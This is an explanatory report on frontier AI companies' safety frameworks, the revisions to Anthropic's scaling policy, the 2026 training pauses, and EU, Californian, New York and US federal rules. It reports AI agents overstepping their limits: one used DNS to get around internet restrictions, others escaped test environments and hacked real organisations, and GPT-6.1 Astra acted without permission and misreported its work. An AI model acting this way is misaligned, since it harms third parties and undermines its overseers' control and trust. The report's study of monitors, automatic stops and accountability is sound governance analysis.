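Some laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but these laws may not cover everything a company has promised. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go further than the law requires. OpenAI can still change those additional practices.

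## What did AI companies do when their conditions were met?

Shortly before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. If it could, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3, which Anthropic was still building. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells the story from Bloomberg, adds that Amodei found the decision painful.

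That delay was short, and the tests gave a clear answer. Three months later they didn't.

### The ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons but couldn't rule it out, so it added the protections as a precaution.

Anthropic had published an outline of its plans in October 2024. Against misuse, it planned four layers:

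- vetting of customers who need exemptions from the filters
- classifiers that check requests and answers in real time
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one
- procedures for blocking newly discovered jailbreaks quickly

Anthropic planned to protect the weights by ending permanent high-level access to them, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, and allowing only approved software on staff computers. It also planned to use fake model weights as bait for intruders and to search its offices for listening devices.

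The outline was not binding, but Anthropic now promises to maintain similar protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, paid and unpaid attempts to find jailbreaks, intelligence on possible attackers, and several security controls.

Anthropic has described the burden on its operations only as "reasonable", without giving a figure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the policy's third version, stresses how much effort the protections took. Users also bore part of the burden whenever a filter refused a harmless question.

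This is the clearest case of a company keeping a conditional commitment. The condition was arguably met, and Anthropic added expensive protections without waiting for proof that it was. But that month Anthropic had also made the commitment easier to keep by changing its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic later used the term "zone of ambiguity" for the range in which it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and newer models had made the tested one out of date before the trial ended.

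Anthropic switched on its own filters even though it wasn't sure its model was dangerous. That uncertainty was a bigger problem for the company's hope that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, because it left Anthropic with a weak case for asking its rivals to spend money.

The same problem arose with automated research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised a few months earlier. Two weeks later,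 it replaced the policy with one that did not include the threshold.

### What version 3.0 changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the protections weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that language. GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, compares the old and new versions.

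| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated research | Written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Goals from the safety roadmap once AI doubles the pace of progress |
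| Effect of rivals' behaviour | High protections, which Anthropic may lower if rivals have weaker ones | Lower protections, which Anthropic raises if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Tests and safeguards for particular models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections in place. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose mitigations work better, if it can do so at a similar cost.

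Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of meeting the higher security standards alone. It could have defined those standards loosely so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

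Another reason, according to GovAI, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced it to add very burdensome mitigations or pause. Critics have the same worry about any commitment that becomes burdensome when triggered, and it carries more weight coming from a company that had operated under one for over two years.

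The argument from competition is plausible but untested. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that reckless developers would overtake a careful one that paused. According to the policy itself, this situation "has not yet arisen".

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate protections would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A pause would have been a strong signal that the danger was serious. A risk report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without becoming more open in return.

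They suggest that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Those commitments would have demanded little of the company. And if regulation is the only solution to the competitive problem, as Anthropic's reasoning suggests, the company should have been campaigning harder for it.

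In the policy's favour, GovAI argues that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the risk from rivals' models. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also value the new reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's own staff use.

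Their objection to the second option also applies to the new policy. Anthropic can still justify a release partly by comparing its models with rivals', so it still has a reason to make the added risk look small. This is harder to do quietly under the new policy, because Anthropic must explain the comparison in its risk report and get approval from its board and its oversight trust.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

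The blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that it abandoned promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. Other critics say that people chose where to work partly because they believed Anthropic would pause.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company is responsible for that impression. But he says he always expected the policy to change fundamentally, because nobody had tried this kind of risk management before. He has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He also thinks a rigid promise can force a company to spend effort on measures that turn out not to help safety. In his own earlier writing on conditional commitments, he put most of his hope in regulation and included escape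 clauses.

Karnofsky's position has been fairly consistent, but he was not at Anthropic when it made the promises, and the text people could read at the time matters more. In 2023 the escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Someone who joined the company in early 2024 because of the pause commitment had good reason to think it was nearly unconditional. The commitment was much weaker by 2026, even before Anthropic removed it.

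There is no public evidence that Anthropic refused to pause when the old policy required it. In that narrow sense, it amended its commitment rather than breaking it. But a conditional commitment is meant to settle a hard decision before the pressure arrives, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the pressure was building. thezvi now reads the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems right for most of it, though the promises to maintain ASL-3 and publish risk reports are firmer.

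### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated research. It also stated explicitly that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the company's oversight trust ask for outside review of a risk report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
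- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between risk reports.
- Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. It requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report.

The changes to oversight make the policy somewhat stricter, but the changes to thresholds are harder to assess. According to its August risk report, Anthropic has updated its thresholds for both automated research and new weapons since the previous report, so readers can't directly compare the two reports' conclusions about either.

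None of the revisions restored the general promise to pause. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development and release only if it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead. The requirement lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it is least likely to apply when the race is close.

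There are now two ways to reach the policy's threshold for automated research. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to become twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the difference and the trend looks likely to speed up further. In November, METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, probably due mostly to AI. That is very close to the twofold speed-up in the policy, although METR's comparison period may not match the policy's.

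Later that month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to a Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. Anthropic would not have to stop if it reached the threshold for automated research. At that point it plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and assess its models' behaviour and publish the results, with at least one outside review.

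### The delays of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped or postponed work several times in the second half of 2026. The table covers the main cases.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face breach and the abilities of its Astra model | Two weeks |
| Around September 1 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in July | Several weeks |
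| September 25 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions | Until OpenAI had confirmed a repair and done more security tests |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | Cancelled |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | More time for security and alignment | At least six weeks |
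| November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Safety measures needed to keep up | No fixed end |

In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was connected to the live internet. During the pause that followed, Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person. It had already been moving product engineers to security work since April, and moved about 150 in total.

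OpenAI's September halt began with a training exercise in which an agent had to identify someone from clues in a blog post. The agent was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found it could still reach the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses, and used this to pass questions to a public chatbot. It tested the method by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, four of them about other ways to reach the web.

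OpenAI had introduced a 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts that summer, which should have stopped the run. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically. A person stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The automatic stop had failed in a real incident within weeks of its introduction. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the internet. It then stopped far more than the one run, and abandoned the model involved even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

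OpenAI separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better than its predecessor and gave up less often on hard tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when doing so could be risky, and misled users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base.

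OpenAI held back a model for a reason outside its main conditional commitments, since none of the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework covers honesty or obedience to instructions. The decision is encouraging evidence about the company's judgment in this case, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the framework and can't hold the company to the same standard next time.

In November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pretraining from that month to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. This announcement did not follow an incident either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower development but rejects a complete halt. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of staff to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over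 100 more. It was also setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is intended to slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one. Safety and security research is exempt.

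### Could outsiders check the delays?

Outsiders could check some of the incidents behind the delays better than the delays themselves. Both companies asked METR to review the summer's incidents. The UK institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It sometimes reasoned that an action was off limits and took it anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards and that the model may have recognised the simulation. These figures make OpenAI's concern about GPT-6.1 Astra more believable, but they also leave it unclear why GPT-6 Astra had been good enough to release.

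Anthropic's postponement is harder to verify. The technology blog techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. But Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, published on October 26. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. That risk made the prospectus better evidence of the delay than the company's own safety policy, although securities law was not designed to enforce AI safety commitments.

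The 14-day wait has a similar weakness. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and according to the blog, nobody appears to be checking those decisions. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with "employee-like access", could check them. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything that phrase suggests, partly to protect commercial secrets.

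Critics also doubt how much Anthropic gave up. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9, three weeks before it announced the hold on general releases. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that the delay did the company no harm, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Amodei argues that six weeks matters because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead unless rivals slowed down too.

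Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. The November delay was more deliberate than the earlier ones but hardly more predictable. Amodei also promises in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gives no threshold or test for this, and thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out that the condition had been met. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

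The delays complicate the argument over version 3.0. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old policy, yet the company paused training within months of dropping the promise. It evidently did not need a written commitment to pause briefly. It is still unknown whether any company would accept a long pause when a rival was about to overtake it.

### Commitments kept, amended and broken

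There is less evidence about the rest of the industry. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published one, although the original sixteen had promised to do so by early 2025.

Most of the evidence about whether AI companies follow their published frameworks comes from the companies' own admissions. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and found four shortfalls. It had finished one set of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the tests named in the framework without updating the framework. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the framework required.

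Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is probably true of the late tests, but the weaker testing methods are more concerning, because a model that seems harmless in a poor test may never trigger the protections it needs.

| Commitment | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: add ASL-3 protections when a model may need them | Activated in May 2025, though a gap in the classifiers later went unnoticed for eleven months | Mostly kept |
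| Anthropic: publish regular risk reports | Published on schedule up to August 2026 | Kept so far |
| Anthropic: test every three months | Missed by three days in 2024, then extended to six months | Broken, then amended |
| Anthropic: pause if protections aren't ready | Removed in February 2026 | Amended before a known breach |
| OpenAI: stop a suspicious run if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes | Run continued for about two and a half hours in September 2026 | Broken |
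| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | At least 8 of 20 had none by December 2025 | Broken by several companies |

Anthropic appears in this table so often partly because it has promised and disclosed more than most developers. A company with a vague framework and no public record of its failures would have fewer broken commitments to list, so a simple count of lapses would reward secrecy.

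Some amendments, such as the longer testing interval, are good corrections. Anthropic also sets some goals it isn't sure it can meet. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would beat its outside jailbreak hunters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), and it finished early. But the company may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, so people relying on a commitment may get no notice before it changes.

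## What have governments required of AI developers?

The European Union and California have turned some of these promises into legal duties. Developers of the most capable models must now write a safety framework and follow it, and authorities can fine those that don't. Congress has passed no such law. But in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to shut down two models, and officials asked OpenAI to let them approve the first customers for one of its models.

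### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (1 followed by 25 zeros). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below that threshold.

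Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model must:

- test it, including with simulated attacks
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

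The safety chapter starts with a framework much like the ones companies already had. For each systemic risk, the developer must define tiers based on what a model can do. METR quotes the Code as requiring that the tiers be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. A developer must therefore plan for a more dangerous model than the one it has, which gives it a better chance of building mitigations in time. But a measurable tier can still be lax, as xAI's limit on dishonesty was.

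Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; computer attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They can't drop a risk on the grounds that it no longer fits their own definition of severe harm, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025.

The developer must do a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of time or computing power. It continues to monitor the model after release.

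The developer must also write a Model Report, which is close to a safety case. It explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what would make that explanation stop being true. The developer must send the report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, by the time of release, although a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary.

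The Code sets deadlines for a developer's first report on a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Commission could not enforce these requirements until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model, either itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to add mitigations, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 2026). These powers work best on models that developers host themselves, since nobody can fully recall published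 weights.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The first serious use of these powers concerns incidents from summer 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments and attacked real organisations. OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw in internal software and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude gained access to the real internet because Irregular, a company that helps test Anthropic's models, had misconfigured a simulated environment. According to KultureGeek, Claude then got into the systems of three organisations with fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

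Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts on October 9. On their advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission had received the replies by November 24. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has officially confirmed only the requests for information, and it has not fined anyone.

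The companies may have a defence in Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act therefore doesn't apply to models still in testing. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 mentions risks that come from a model's development. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

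On that reading, the Act wouldn't require a developer to build a secure test environment until a model had escaped from it. Bloomberg's sources describe a more useful theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This fits Article 55 better, but a court might decide that it narrows the exemption too much. Both companies have also signed the Code, which calls for risk assessment throughout development. Their signatures help the Commission show what they agreed to do, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

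The exemption covers only the period before release, so the case for applying it is weaker if customers could already use the model. Whatever the Commission decides, the law has a gap, because it focuses on the moment of sale and much of the danger from misbehaviour comes earlier, during training and internal use.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

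The law, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses mitigations, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and handles risks from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

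With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report that summarises its assessment of these risks and describes how far outsiders took part in it. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, including models the public may never see.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at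 Hugging Face might therefore not qualify. The EU's Code would require a developer to report a theft of weights within five days even if nobody was harmed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The amended law keeps the original 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

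| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
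| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

Large developers could face much higher fines in Europe than in California. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. In California, the maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of its annual revenue.

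### Whose standards do these laws enforce?

The state laws mostly make a company follow standards that it wrote itself. They still improve on the Seoul commitments, because large developers in California are now legally required to publish a framework. California also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Protecting employees is valuable because most of what outsiders know about broken commitments comes from the companies' own admissions, and the threat of a fine gives companies a new reason not to admit anything.

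SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but a regulator can't object on the grounds that the justification is bad. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, and Anthropic had published the new version and its justification by the day the change took effect.

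A law like this also rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises to stop any suspicious training run within 30 minutes, and another promises to "respond appropriately". If each company lets such a run continue for two hours, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

The EU can do more about a weak framework because the Commission can disagree with a developer's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. To use that power well, the Commission needs staff who can tell when a developer is wrong. Even METR, with unusually good access, could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold.

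These laws let companies replace a bad test without waiting for a legislature. But they also leave the hardest question, how much risk is too much, largely to the companies they regulate.

### The federal interventions of June 2026

The federal government had much less law to work with and moved much faster. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. Developers could offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. Officials wanted early access to look for threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse.

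Anthropic had worked with the government to find security flaws in Fable 5, and officials did not object when it announced plans to release the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. After Fable 5 came out on June 9, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's filters.

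On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The department relied on export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from other countries. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. It probably had little choice, because millions of foreign nationals live in the United States and an online service can't easily check each user's nationality.

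The government then pressed OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5.6. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during a preview. The Decoder reports that the government's request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Altman had already shared the plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called to warn him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

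OpenAI announced the preview on June 26 and gave the government details of the partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The company described the arrangement as a short-term step and hoped for a wider release within weeks.

On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work on standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

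OpenAI had wanted the temporary arrangement to lead to "a repeatable process for future model releases". The White House's main public agreement with developers since then, an accord from September, does not include such a process. The accord relies on the companies' own controls and auditors, and none of the deadlines the White House announced for it in December requires a developer to show a model to the government before release. Government review therefore remains formally voluntary, but developers know from June what might happen if officials are unhappy.

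### Was the government right to step in?

There is a good case that somebody other than Anthropic should have been able to stop the release. Anthropic had decided for itself that its safeguards were strong enough. A government may also know things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't. Officials also acted within three days of the launch, whereas the Commission was still deciding in December whether to open proceedings about events in July. During the shutdown, Anthropic built a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass.

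The order was a poor match for the danger. It restricted users by nationality, but a way past the filters is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. It also cut off defenders. Anthropic's partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software, lost access for at least two weeks. And if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers.

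The process was worse, because the government set out its demands in a private letter and other developers could not learn what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order also raised legal questions about whether export controls can cover access to an AI model. When the head of the EPA refused to give carmakers more time in 1972, they could challenge the decision in open court, and the judges sent it back for a better justification. Anthropic negotiated an end to the order in private, and the public learned little about why the government changed its mind.

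The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post around the time of the order. The restrictions on OpenAI suggest that the government's concerns were not limited to a company it disliked. But OpenAI was allowed to start with a small group of customers, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using.

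A required test before release would have addressed most of these complaints. Officials had a chance to object to Fable 5 before June 9, when a delay would have cost Anthropic some revenue but barely affected its customers. The FDA learned from accelerated approval that permission is harder to withdraw than to withhold.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both have their own safety frameworks.

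The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

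The accord's controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. They apply during training, the period that the EU and its critics are arguing about. The accord also provides for an outside audit, which SB 53 does not require.

But the accord is not a law. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, no federal agency supervises it, and nobody certifies that a company complies. It also sets no technical standards for the audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

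The original document had no dates. The government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates. SpaceX replaces xAI on the December list.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
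| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These steps come in an awkward order. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have any standards for the auditor to check. The audit itself has no deadline, so the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. Companies only have to "aim" to hold that meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

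The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce the accord anyway, because it can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that breaks a public promise may have done so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a strength of the accord because it gives the government some leverage without a licensing system. The December dates make enforcement more practical, since it would be much easier to prove that a company had not hired an auditor than to prove that its controls were not "robust".

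The Cato Institute also likes that companies can choose their own auditors, since a government might license auditors badly. But a company can also choose an auditor that asks few questions, like the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case. An audit under the accord will be much more useful if the auditor can publish its findings and say when the company has withheld evidence, as METR could in its November review of Anthropic.

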